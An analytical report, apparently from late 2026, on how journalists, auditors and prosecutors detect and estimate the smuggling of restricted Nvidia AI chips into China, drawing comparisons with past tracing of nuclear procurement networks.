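In August, the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and its reporter spoke to 11 of them. Several traders said customers often ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. One trader showed evidence of a $103 million shipment of more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland that April, as summarised in The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. That is about $50,000 a chip, twice the manufacturer's price for an H100 and within the usual grey-market range.

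The price makes the trader's story plausible, though any trader would know the going rate. The sales were much larger than earlier reports had suggested, but the *Times* could not establish exact quantities and found no evidence that the chips came directly from Nvidia. Its 100 shops cannot be added to the *Journal*'s 70 distributors, because the two newspapers examined the same market within weeks of each other and probably found many of the same dealers.

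The Information reported that a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s came from an electrical appliance company in eastern China. The company went to a broker in Malaysia, who arranged for it to set up a shell company there with no visible link to its Chinese parent.

The broker calls himself William, so nobody can look him up in a company register. But one detail of his account can be checked, because the order was big enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, which should have a record of it.

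Epoch AI's list of reported cases ranges from a college student with six A100s and a Shenzhen merchant with 60 to a broker called Mike, whose 4,800 chips resold for $230 million. It is unclear how much of the small dealers' stock comes from the large operations and how much from people carrying a few chips at a time. This uncertainty affects any estimate of total smuggled chips based on a count of vendors.

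### Contracts worth a billion dollars

The *Financial Times* relied more on documents. It used sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals to report in July 2025 that smugglers had brought in more than $1 billion of chips. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. The B200 was the most sought-after chip and the most widely available. Supermicro servers came up repeatedly, especially in Gate of the Era's sales, and the reporters also found Dell and Asus machines.

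A signed contract is better evidence than a conversation because it commits two parties to a model and a price, but it is still only a promise to deliver. The contracts also cover only sales inside China, so they do not show who exported the chips. American prosecutors later accused Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, and Epoch AI cannot tell how many of the chips in the *Financial Times* report came from that alleged scheme.

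In August 2025 Gamers Nexus, an American YouTube channel that reviews computer hardware, released a film of more than three hours on the trade. It shows some of the hardware and includes interviews with people who buy, sell and repair restricted Nvidia cards. But a graphics card filmed in China could have arrived before the controls, and interviews with small dealers don't show how large the trade in servers is.

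### Purchase notices

Chinese universities, research institutes and government bodies spend public money and publish notices of many of their purchases. Typically, the buyer first publishes a notice that describes what it wants and invites bids, then a second that names the winning supplier and the price. Either notice may give the exact model, so an analyst can collect them in bulk and search for "A100", or for servers that normally contain restricted chips.

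C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for the *New York Times* in 2024 and identified 12 state-affiliated bodies that had bought restricted chips after October 2022. Some were on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation, while others were large universities or laboratories. According to The Decoder, buyers used the chips in research on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters.

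Reuters had published a smaller study that April. It reviewed hundreds of tender documents and, investingLive reported, found ten Chinese organizations that had obtained advanced Nvidia chips inside Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte servers. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), Reuters could not determine whether the resellers had bought the servers before the US tightened its rules in November 2023. Nearly all purchase notices have this problem, because they give the date of the sale to the final buyer, not the date of export.

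C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), the most recent study of universities, found that Chinese universities and research institutions procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. The buyers were in six cities from Beijing to Kunming. Many of the chips were part of large orders covering several products and vendors, and the suppliers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. Fifty-six chips would fill only seven servers, but C4ADS treats this figure, like its count of shipments, as a minimum.

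The fact sheet gives four examples.

| Institution | Stated purpose | Hardware | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking University Health Science Centre | Medical AI | Nvidia network switch, Dell storage, Huawei server | Contract awarded |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Communications management platform | Four A100 GPUs | Contract awarded |
| Shanghai Maritime University | Remote control of a container terminal | Two A800 GPUs and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards | Tender only |
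| Minzu University of China | Smart classrooms | Facial-recognition server | Contract awarded |

Of the four examples, only the academy's purchase is an awarded contract that names a restricted GPU. The network switch is subject to US controls but is not an AI chip, and the entry for the facial-recognition server doesn't name a chip model. Nvidia designed the A800 for the Chinese market after the first chip rule and could lawfully ship it there until November 2023, so Shanghai Maritime University may have been looking for old stock. The academy's A100s could also have entered China before October 2022. The academy's supplier, a subsidiary of the state-linked Tsinghua Unigroup, was not an authorised Nvidia distributor in June 2026, which makes an irregular source more likely but does not show when the chips were imported. C4ADS supplies the underlying documents on request, and these may be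 stronger evidence than the four examples.

Purchase notices will become harder to interpret now that some H200 sales are legal. Liu reported in *China Restricts Nvidia Chip Purchases to Special Circumstances* that the Chinese government told some technology companies it would approve H200 purchases only in special cases, such as university research laboratories. So a university that announces an H200 purchase today may have permission from both the US and Chinese governments.

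### What military buyers ask for

Chinese military units also publish purchase requests. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in the purchases. Many notices on official military procurement channels openly named Nvidia products. Others gave only technical specifications, from which the analysts identified the chip. In the same records, the *New York Times* found about 500 instances of military units trying to obtain Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of these units work on simulations of nuclear explosions.

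The 500 instances are attempts, so they overstate the number of purchases. The records also begin in 2019, three years before the chip controls. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, use similar documents and describe them as the Chinese military's "AI Wish List". That description seems right for a notice with no matching award. Such a notice is good evidence that a unit believed it could get the chip, or at least thought it worth asking.

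Official procurement data conceals some buyers' names. The Wire China explains that a concealed name generally indicates a sensitive, state-controlled organisation, and it counted such buyers alongside sanctioned ones. The assumption is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check it case by case.

Plans are even weaker evidence, because a company seeking investment approval has reason to name the best chip available, whether or not it has a supplier. Bloomberg used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to show that Chinese companies hoped to install more than 115,000 high-end Nvidia GPUs in desert data centres, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*.

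### India's nuclear tenders

Nuclear researchers have used public tenders in much the same way. The Indian half of *Trick of the Trade* covers plants that India keeps outside IAEA inspection. Margolin and Bukharin gathered more than 40,000 nuclear-related tender records, standardised the names of companies and plants, and kept the contracts for seven facilities that earlier researchers had identified as uninspected. They could not start from a list of known buyers, as they had for Pakistan, because no government publishes one for India's nuclear programme.

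They found 222 contractors, 86 of which had worked for two or more of the seven facilities. Most of the business was with power stations. The Madras Atomic Power Station had 108 contractors and the uninspected units at Tarapur had 100, while the Rare Materials Plant had seven. The plant uses gas centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium for naval reactors, and possibly for weapons. Researchers had watched its construction in satellite images but knew little about its suppliers.

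The seven contractors had orders for equipment including vacuum pumps, valves, pressure transducers and mass spectrometers. Margolin and Bukharin then looked up the same companies in Indian trade data. Between January 2017 and July 2019 the seven imported 8,478 shipments worth about $51 million, mainly from Japan, China, Germany, South Korea and the US. Their purchase orders from the Rare Materials Plant totalled $1.5 million, less than 3 per cent of the value of their imports, so any one shipment probably went to another customer.

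The combination works better when the goods match. One Indian company received nine shipments of nuclear-grade graphite gaskets from China in 2018. The shipments alone would mean little, because most modern graphite is nuclear-grade. But the company had also won 25 orders for gaskets from Indian nuclear facilities between 2015 and 2019. Nine of the orders specified graphite filling, and some of the gaskets were for uninspected reactors. Margolin and Bukharin call this a risk and do not claim to have traced a gasket into a reactor. A Chinese purchase notice for an H100 server is more specific than the gasket orders, but usually has no matching import record.

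Tenders also leave out direct sales between governments. Russia has historically been one of India's main nuclear suppliers, but it barely appears among the contractors' sources because Russian companies ship mostly to India's state-owned nuclear corporation.

### Buyers who could not publish

India could publish tenders because its nuclear programme is no secret. It has tested weapons and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran and Libya had joined, promising not to build weapons, so a public request for centrifuge parts would have exposed their weapons programmes. They also had no use for open competition, because only a few sellers could supply what they wanted. Libya, for example, bought almost everything from Khan's network.

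Researchers therefore had to rely on private requests. Covert buyers still had to tell suppliers what they needed, which left invoices, drawings and letters in the suppliers' files. Examples include the Bikar papers and a set of telexes from the early 1990s that the Institute for Science and International Security analysed in 2012. In the telexes, a military-linked Iranian research centre ordered equipment from foreign firms in the name of Sharif University in Tehran. C4ADS similarly alleges that Chinese universities use their academic status to justify imports. The Iranian orders became public about 20 years after they were sent, while some of the Chinese notices came to light within a year.

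Suppliers' files are much harder to obtain than purchase notices. Margolin and Bukharin list purchase requests to nuclear suppliers among the useful records that the public cannot see. In Libya's case, outsiders obtained such files only after the network collapsed.

### Servers as security for loans

Private Chinese companies buy most of the smuggled chips, and they don't publish tenders. But they often borrow to pay for servers or lease them from a finance company, and the lender files a record of its claim to the machines in case the customer stops paying. These filings describe the equipment in detail, and reporters used them for three stories in November 2026.

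Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) drew on dozens of filings in a Chinese central-bank registry of equipment that secures loans and leases. The filings list up to 764 servers and computing modules. Corporate records connect the companies that raised money against this equipment to the sister and husband of Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Much of the equipment was at the Yangtze River Delta computing centre in Shanghai. Nvidia and the main companies named did not respond to Reuters, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

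The filings do not show that the servers held banned chips, or when they entered China. One entry describes 128 servers with 1,024 GPUs and a combined computing power of 989 petaflops, or about 966 trillion calculations a second for each GPU. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion for 16-bit arithmetic and the H20 at less than a sixth of that, so these were almost certainly not H20s. They could have been H100s, H200s or H800s. Nvidia could sell the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to China until November 2023. The leases that Reuters dated run from May to December 2024, but a company can lease out machines it has had for a year.

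A separate inventory lists more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 network cards at the Shanghai site. An eight-GPU H100-generation server normally uses eight to ten of them, so the cards could equip 1,000 servers or more. That suggests the site had, or planned to have, more machines than the loan records list, although servers with lawful chips use the same cards.

### The Moonshot filing

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, appears in a second set of documents. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report of 10 November. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 Supermicro servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, western China. The rent was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million a server, which Bloomberg estimated was 350 per cent above the American rate.

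The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents do not show where that company got them. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank to pay for the servers, with the machines and the Moonshot contract as security.

Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the owner of the servers and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. A borrower with a famous tenant looks safer to a bank, so Lingmeixin had a motive to overstate its connection with Moonshot. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot no longer appeared in the records. The change may have corrected an error or hidden a true entry. The White House has separately accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on banned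 chips, but that allegation does not establish who rented these servers.

Moonshot's denial covers only its own part in the deal. The loan is better evidence on whether the servers exist, because a bank has reason to check machines it lends against. Nvidia says the firms involved are not its customers, and Supermicro says it does no business with them. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained an export licence.

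### The rack in Shanghai

The strongest of the three cases relies on a serial number. On 27 November Bloomberg reported that Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged an Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack to a bank as security for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan. The rack was at the same Yangtze delta site. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries the Bloomberg report, describes the product as two metres tall, with 72 chips and a weight that can exceed 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's chief executive once said such systems were too big to smuggle.

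A filing from another company, Shanghai Kezhan, describes a GB200 server at the site, and Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips. The date of import matters less for the GB300 and GB200 than for older models because both use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have needed a US licence for China since they first went on sale.

Bloomberg's reporters looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built it (Stan 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Gigabyte at first declined to name its customer. Three days later it said at a press conference, reported by TechSpot, that it had matched the serial numbers to a sale to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025 and did not know how the hardware had reached China.

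This is much better evidence than a dealer's word, because the serial number comes from a filing that its makers did not expect reporters to read, and the manufacturer confirmed the sale from its own books. But a serial number on a form is weaker evidence than a sighting, and no reporter has described seeing the rack. The loan also looks large for one rack. Smuggled B200 servers sold for $61,000 or so per chip in 2025, and at that price 72 chips would be worth about $4.4 million, so either prices had risen steeply or Shuoyao offered other security as well. Shuoyao calls its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

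The route is now untraced only between the Malaysian customer and Shanghai. Gigabyte requires its customers to promise in writing not to divert servers. It believes it made some smaller deliveries to the same buyer after the late-2025 sale. It has not publicly identified the buyer, and at the time of its announcement no American official or Taiwanese prosecutor had asked it to.

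## Checking deliveries against what is installed

Reporters used a serial number to trace one rack to its origin. Investigators can check more broadly by listing everything a company received, looking for it at the company's sites, and trying to find out what happened to whatever is missing. UN inspectors checked Iraq's nuclear purchases this way after 1991, and Nvidia tried the same method on Megaspeed in 2025.

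A mistake in either count can create a gap between the equipment delivered and the equipment installed. The delivery count will be too high if it includes cancelled orders, or counts the same goods twice because a distributor handled them on the way. The installed count will be too low if some equipment is still in boxes, in transit or in a warehouse the inspectors did not visit. The buyer may also have lawfully resold or returned some of the goods. A delivery that arrives the week after an inspection can also appear in the delivery count but not the installed count.

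An incomplete list of deliveries causes the opposite mistake, which is harder to notice. Inspectors may find everything on the list and conclude that nothing is missing.

A gap between the material bought and the parts seized may mean little on its own. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium for Libya's centrifuges, and the tubes for the casings seized at Taranto account for only about 90. The other 210 tonnes did not necessarily go to another secret customer, because SCOPE also made other parts, may have shipped casings earlier, and may have had metal left over.

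### Iraq's account of its purchases

In the 1980s Iraq secretly bought equipment abroad for a nuclear weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give the programme up, and an IAEA unit, the Action Team, investigated what Iraq had bought and built. According to *Preventing Illegal Exports* (2002), an overview from Albright's institute, ISIS, the team obtained information from Iraq about its purchases and systematically checked it against suppliers' files, trade records and intelligence, which governments had agreed to provide under the Council's resolutions.

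The comparison exposed purchases that Iraq had not declared. In January 1992 inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with information from the German government about exports of centrifuge materials. The officials then acknowledged buying about 100 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuge rotors, and several thousand partly finished components. The steel was enough for several thousand centrifuges. The officials said they had melted down or crushed the material before the inspections began.

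The German records showed that the steel had gone to Iraq, but not whether it had become rotors, scrap or hidden stock. To find out, the inspectors had to visit Iraqi sites, question the engineers and sample the melted metal. Iraq had to admit them because it had lost a war and was under sanctions. The inspectors also needed other governments to open files that companies would not have shown to a private researcher. Even with these powers, the work took several years. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), by 2002 Iraq was still the only country to have described in detail how it bought goods for a secret weapons programme.

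Nobody investigating the chip trade has comparable authority. Reporters can count imports in trade data, but they cannot enter a data centre without an invitation. Nvidia can ask its customers for access and stop supplying those that refuse, but it has no right to search their buildings.

### Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips

Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs imported by Megaspeed between 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. That is about $34,000 a GPU, between the manufacturers' prices for an H100 and a B200, so the two figures are consistent.

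Nvidia counted the installed chips in late 2025, when it audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. Its staff catalogued servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs, about 50,000 (37 per cent) fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Most of the missing chips seem to have been from the Blackwell generation, and Epoch AI estimates that they were worth about $1.7 billion and had the computing power of about 111,000 H100s.

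Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, describes the 50,000 differently. In this version, also from Bloomberg's reporting, Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that count was 50,000 short.

Both versions may describe the same mistake. If Nvidia's staff worked from an incomplete sales list, they could have found 86,000 GPUs, matched them to the list and concluded that nothing was missing. That would explain why Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. This is a guess, but the possibility is a good reason to get the delivery count from a source other than the seller.

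### Nvidia's second search

In December 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it found. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, and Jensen Huang said it had "counted every one", according to Grunewald.

If Huang is right, the gap closes and the main numerical evidence that Megaspeed sent chips to China disappears. "Substantially" is a weaker claim, because even a 1% shortfall on 136,000 chips would be 1,360 chips, or 170 eight-chip servers worth about $46 million. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told Congress that in 2025 he might not have considered a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways from NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026).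 A tolerance of 50 chips cannot explain a gap of 50,000. Nvidia could answer most of these questions by publishing the number of chips it found at each site.

Huang has since become more cautious. In his written statement to two House committees on 1 December 2026, he wrote "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Two days later, as Hanson (2026) pointed out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, his statement to the Senate Banking Committee read "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". The later sentence would remain true even if investigators proved that Megaspeed had diverted chips. Huang added that Nvidia had teams looking into recent media reports. If Nvidia had counted every chip, it would seem to have little need to change the wording, though lawyers may have advised the change regardless of the count.

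At the Senate hearing, Huang also explained why Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed. Some of the equipment was still in boxes, and Nvidia met resistance when it tried to examine certain units, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Unopened boxes could innocently explain a low count of installed chips. Resistance to inspection is more suspicious, although a customer might also object to strangers handling expensive machines it had promised to clients.

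Huang may not be the best witness on the details, since he said he learned of the decision only afterwards. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he had told the House committees two days earlier that he did not know or recall why Nvidia stopped the sales, or how many chips it had sold to Megaspeed. The committee's Republican majority wrote that summary and chose what to include.

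### Two operators who had no servers

Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to discuss this with Bloomberg.

If the two operators are right, and were talking about the time of the audit, then Nvidia's list of sites was wrong. Some of the 86,000 chips it reported finding might be missing too, and the gap could be larger than 50,000. Alternatively, Megaspeed could have moved its servers out after Nvidia's visit, and its largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant. An operator may also have leased a hall to one company without knowing that the servers inside belonged to another.

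### Imports after the sales ban

In November 2025 Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 GB300 chips into Malaysia, worth about $787 million, according to trade records that Bloomberg examined and Stanciuc summarised. Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed that June. According to its spokesman, the US government has since let Nvidia send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. The November imports do not look like spares, because they were worth about $45,000 a chip and would fill more than 240 racks of the kind in the Shanghai loan filing.

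If the records are accurate, the ban did not stop new hardware from reaching Megaspeed. Server makers may have delivered machines containing chips they had bought earlier, so this would not prove that Nvidia broke its word. Huang and a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments put the ban in June 2025, but Teter told the House committee that he ordered the block in October. An order in October would have left little time to stop deliveries in November.

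Teter also said that Nvidia may not have told server makers about a later block on companies linked to Alice Huang. If Nvidia had not told them about Megaspeed either, they would have had no reason to hold back the servers. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had consulted US officials, who said it did not have to stop supplying Megaspeed.

These imports could also explain part of the gap. Bloomberg's count of 136,000 runs through November 2025 and so probably includes them, but Nvidia's staff may have finished some of their visits before the chips arrived. If the audit missed all 17,544 for that reason, about 32,500 chips would still be unaccounted for.

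### Contracts, a census and an investigation

The delivery count may be too low. On 1 December 2026 Reuters reported that Megaspeed's internal documents record $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to International Business Times' *Reuters* (2026). At $34,000 a GPU, that would buy about 390,000, nearly three times the 136,000 that Bloomberg counted. Companies often cancel or reduce contracts, and related firms may record the same servers more than once. But if Megaspeed received much more than $4.6 billion of hardware, finding all 136,000 GPUs would not account for everything it bought.

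Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full census that found the chips would be strong evidence for Megaspeed, especially if outsiders could check it. But the firm works for Megaspeed, and a count in late 2026 cannot establish where the chips were a year earlier. To be convincing, the census would have to start from the server makers' sales records, not Megaspeed's own inventory.

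The official investigation has not yet produced a public count of missing chips. According to the joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024, and in June 2025 its agents inspected Megaspeed in person with Singaporean police. The statement refers to "potential export control violations". Megaspeed, which BIS has since put on the Entity List, says it did "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

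Epoch AI's simulations include the possibility that Megaspeed sent no chips to China. In the Supermicro case, which has reached an indictment, Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the servers in question went to China.

### Too many servers for the power supply

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, with masterminding a scheme to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors did not name Supermicro in the case. The indictment calls the buyer only "Company-1". Grunewald, relying on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies the recipient as OBON, a Bangkok firm that appears to have no connection with Megaspeed.

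Nobody has published a count of the servers that stayed with the buyer, so Grunewald compares the deliveries with the amount of equipment Thailand could have run. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all the data centres in Thailand together have only a few hundred megawatts.

Anyone can check the first of these figures from the servers' price and power use. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip servers at up to 10.2 kilowatts with H100s and about 14.3 with B200s. An H100 server costs about $200,000, at $25,000 a chip, and a B200 server about $325,000. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s.

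| Assumed hardware | Chips | Servers | Power at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H100 | 100,000 | 12,500 | 128 MW |
| Half H100, half B200 (Epoch AI's count) | 80,000 | 10,000 | 123 MW |
| All B200 | 61,500 | 7,700 | 110 MW |

The mix of chips makes little difference to the total power, because the newer servers use more power but cost more, so the same money buys fewer of them. The chips draw only a little over half of the power. At 700 watts for an H100 and 1,000 for a B200, 80,000 chips would need 68 megawatts, and the rest goes to the other processors, memory, network cards and fans. The table leaves out the cooling of the building, which might add another third in a hot climate, but servers rarely run at full load all the time, so Grunewald's figure of over 100 megawatts looks about right.

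If Thailand had 400 megawatts, the buyer would have needed about 30 per cent of it, and other tenants already occupied much of the space. A little-known company could hardly have done that without landlords and electricity suppliers noticing. Prosecutors similarly alleged that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers.

The power check does not show where the servers went. They could have been in warehouses, which need almost no electricity, or the buyer could have sent them to data centres in other countries. The indictment gives more direct evidence that servers went to China, but for a smaller amount. It alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the servers Company-1 ordered went there through brokers.

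The same check is less useful for Megaspeed. If 80 per cent of the 50,000 missing chips were B200s and the rest H100s, they would need about 84 megawatts, which would be harder to notice in Malaysia because it has far more data-centre capacity than Thailand. Megaspeed's landlords would be a better source. Data centres charge tenants for the power they reserve, so the contracts would show roughly how many servers Megaspeed could run. With the contracts for every site, an investigator could estimate the total without relying on Nvidia or Megaspeed.

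Nuclear analysts cannot use electricity in this way, because gas centrifuges need so little. A modern plant uses roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. At that rate, the 50,000 SWU-a-year plant that Libya ordered would have drawn about 300 kilowatts on average, no more than a few dozen AI servers. Libya's older design might have used several times as much, but still less than many ordinary factories. An enrichment plant is therefore much easier to hide than a large AI data centre, although smuggled chips could be spread among many smaller sites.

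### Serial numbers and other markings

Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the people behind the scheme showed inspectors stand-in servers. Inspectors can therefore learn more by reading serial numbers than by counting machines. Comparing the serial numbers of the machines the seller delivered with those the inspectors found identifies every missing unit. Anyone who later comes across a missing unit's number, as Bloomberg's reporters did in the Shanghai loan filing, can trace the unit to the customer who lost or sold it.

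The Shanghai rack is an example of what such lists could settle. Gigabyte's unnamed Malaysian customer bought it around the time Megaspeed was importing GB300 chips into Malaysia, but press reports name Aivres and Nvidia, not Gigabyte, as Megaspeed's suppliers. If Nvidia recorded serial numbers during its audit, it could check whether the rack's number is among them. If it is, the rack must have left for China after Nvidia's staff saw it. If it isn't, the rack may have belonged to another buyer, or the audit may have missed it.

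Owners can lawfully move GPU boards from one server to another, so a server's serial number may not identify the chips inside it. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell the finished machines to distributors, so several companies would have to combine their sales records to produce a complete list. Outsiders can look up some serial numbers in warranty databases, but they usually don't have the numbers.

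Centrifuge parts from the Khan network rarely had such a clear identity. Small workshops made them to order, and most had no reason to keep a public record of each piece. Inspectors relied instead on the design, the alloy and the exact dimensions, and so recognised the Dutch origin of Iran's machines. They could also test the parts for traces of uranium. By 2005 the IAEA had compared particles of highly enriched uranium from Iranian sites with samples from Pakistani centrifuge parts. It concluded that most of the particles had probably entered Iran on imported equipment, as Iran claimed. The comparison also confirmed where the parts had come from.

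Like servers, standard industrial goods such as pumps, frequency converters and machine tools usually have a maker's plate with a serial number, so an inspector can ask the manufacturer who bought a particular item. But a centrifuge plant contains goods from dozens of manufacturers in many countries, each with its own records, while a few companies make nearly all the servers that matter in the chip cases. In principle, the server makers could list missing machines much faster than the Action Team could reconstruct Iraq's purchases.

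## Estimating the total from the cases that surface

Nobody has a complete list of smuggled chips, so analysts estimate the total from the dealers and shipments that reporters and prosecutors have found. Among the three main public estimates, the lowest median is about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and the highest is equivalent to 660,000 H100s through 2025.

All three use Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each unknown quantity, such as the number of dealers, a range of plausible values and decides how likely each value is. A computer picks a value at random for every unknown, calculates a total, and repeats this many thousands of times. Half of the runs give a total above the median, and the 90 per cent interval leaves out the highest and lowest 5 per cent of totals. The simulation works out what the analyst's assumptions imply but doesn't test whether they are right.

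### Vendors multiplied by chips

In October 2023 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS, estimated a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. By June 2025 the press had reported single orders of several thousand chips, and CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips.

Most of that figure comes from multiplying the estimated number of vendors by their average sales. The *Wall Street Journal* had counted about 70 distributors, and Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own search of Chinese marketplaces. They assumed the true number could be half or double that, and used a range of 38 to 150 vendors. They also assumed that the average vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of the endpoints are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month, which gives about 118,000 chips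 a year.

Grunewald and Fist also modelled a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy large quantities of chips and send some of them to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. The middle values of these ranges would add roughly 65,000 chips. But they gave only a 20 per cent chance that smugglers used both routes, and a 75 per cent chance that they used the vendors alone. They left the remaining 5 per cent for the possibility that the whole framework is wrong.

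The weakest input is the number of chips per vendor. Vendors in the news reports that CNAS collected sold an average of about 200 chips a year, almost exactly the bottom of the assumed range (17 a month). Grunewald and Fist reasoned that a few vendors sell far more, since reporters had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. That is a fair argument, but 75 vendors selling 200 chips each would have sold only 15,000 in the year. Most of the median therefore depends on the biggest dealers' sales, which reporters know least about.

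Grunewald and Fist also made a rough check using online listings. They found 57 for restricted servers, with an average stock of about 1,200 GPUs where sellers gave a figure, and 75 for single cards, with an average of 400. Multiplying the number of listings by the average stock gives about 98,000 chips. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and the total measures stock on one date, not a year's sales.

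Later summaries disagree about the range. The CNAS paper gives only "10,000 to several hundred thousand". Epoch AI gives 20,000 to 800,000 in one place and 17,000 to 772,000 in another, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives about 17,500 to 780,000. The later figures probably come from the published code, whose results can vary slightly between runs. In all of these versions, the top of the range is at least 40 times the bottom.

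### Alleged cases and a detection rate

Epoch AI made two estimates, one from chips leaving the lawful supply chain and one from chips on sale in China. For the first, it listed 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The listed cases involve about 157,000 chips in total, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

The servers in the Supermicro indictment (about 141,000 H100e) and the chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed (about 111,000) make up 89 per cent of the total. Neither allegation has been proved, and both Supermicro's co-founder and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing. The next largest case, at 10,000, concerns the Singapore cloud company Aperia, whose chief executive has pleaded not guilty, according to Grunewald. The evidence is much firmer for Hao Global's 1,776 H100s, which are believed, on the basis of a plea deal, to have reached China.

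Epoch AI then adjusts the list in three steps:

1. It allows for chips in the two big cases that may never have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers did, and anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips.
2. It reduces the total for false or exaggerated reports, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent.
3. It divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled computing power that has come to light. The median rate is 25 per cent, so for every smuggled chip in a known case there are three that nobody has reported.

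The main text gives the 90 per cent interval for the detection rate as 10 to 80 per cent, but a note gives it as 10 to 60 per cent. Using the note's interval would raise the low end of the estimated total.

### A simplified calculation

This calculation can be done by hand with one middle value for each range. It is a simplification of Epoch AI's model.

Three quarters of the Supermicro figure (106,000 H100e), half of the Megaspeed figure (about 55,000) and the other ten cases (30,000) add up to 191,000. Multiplying by 80 per cent for accuracy leaves 153,000, and dividing that by 25 per cent gives 612,000.

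Epoch AI's published median for this side is about 530,000. The quick estimate need not match it, because the simulation uses the whole range of each input, and the median of its results generally differs from what the inputs' middle values give when combined. Epoch AI may also consider the lower Megaspeed figures more likely than the higher ones. Without the adjustments for the two big cases, the quick estimate would be 902,000, so the headline total of alleged cases is a poor starting point.

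The table repeats the calculation with other detection rates and other assumptions about Megaspeed.

| Detection rate | No missing Megaspeed chips reached China | Half did | All did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09 million | 1.53 million | 1.97 million |
| 25% | 434,000 | 612,000 | 790,000 |
| 80% | 136,000 | 191,000 | 247,000 |

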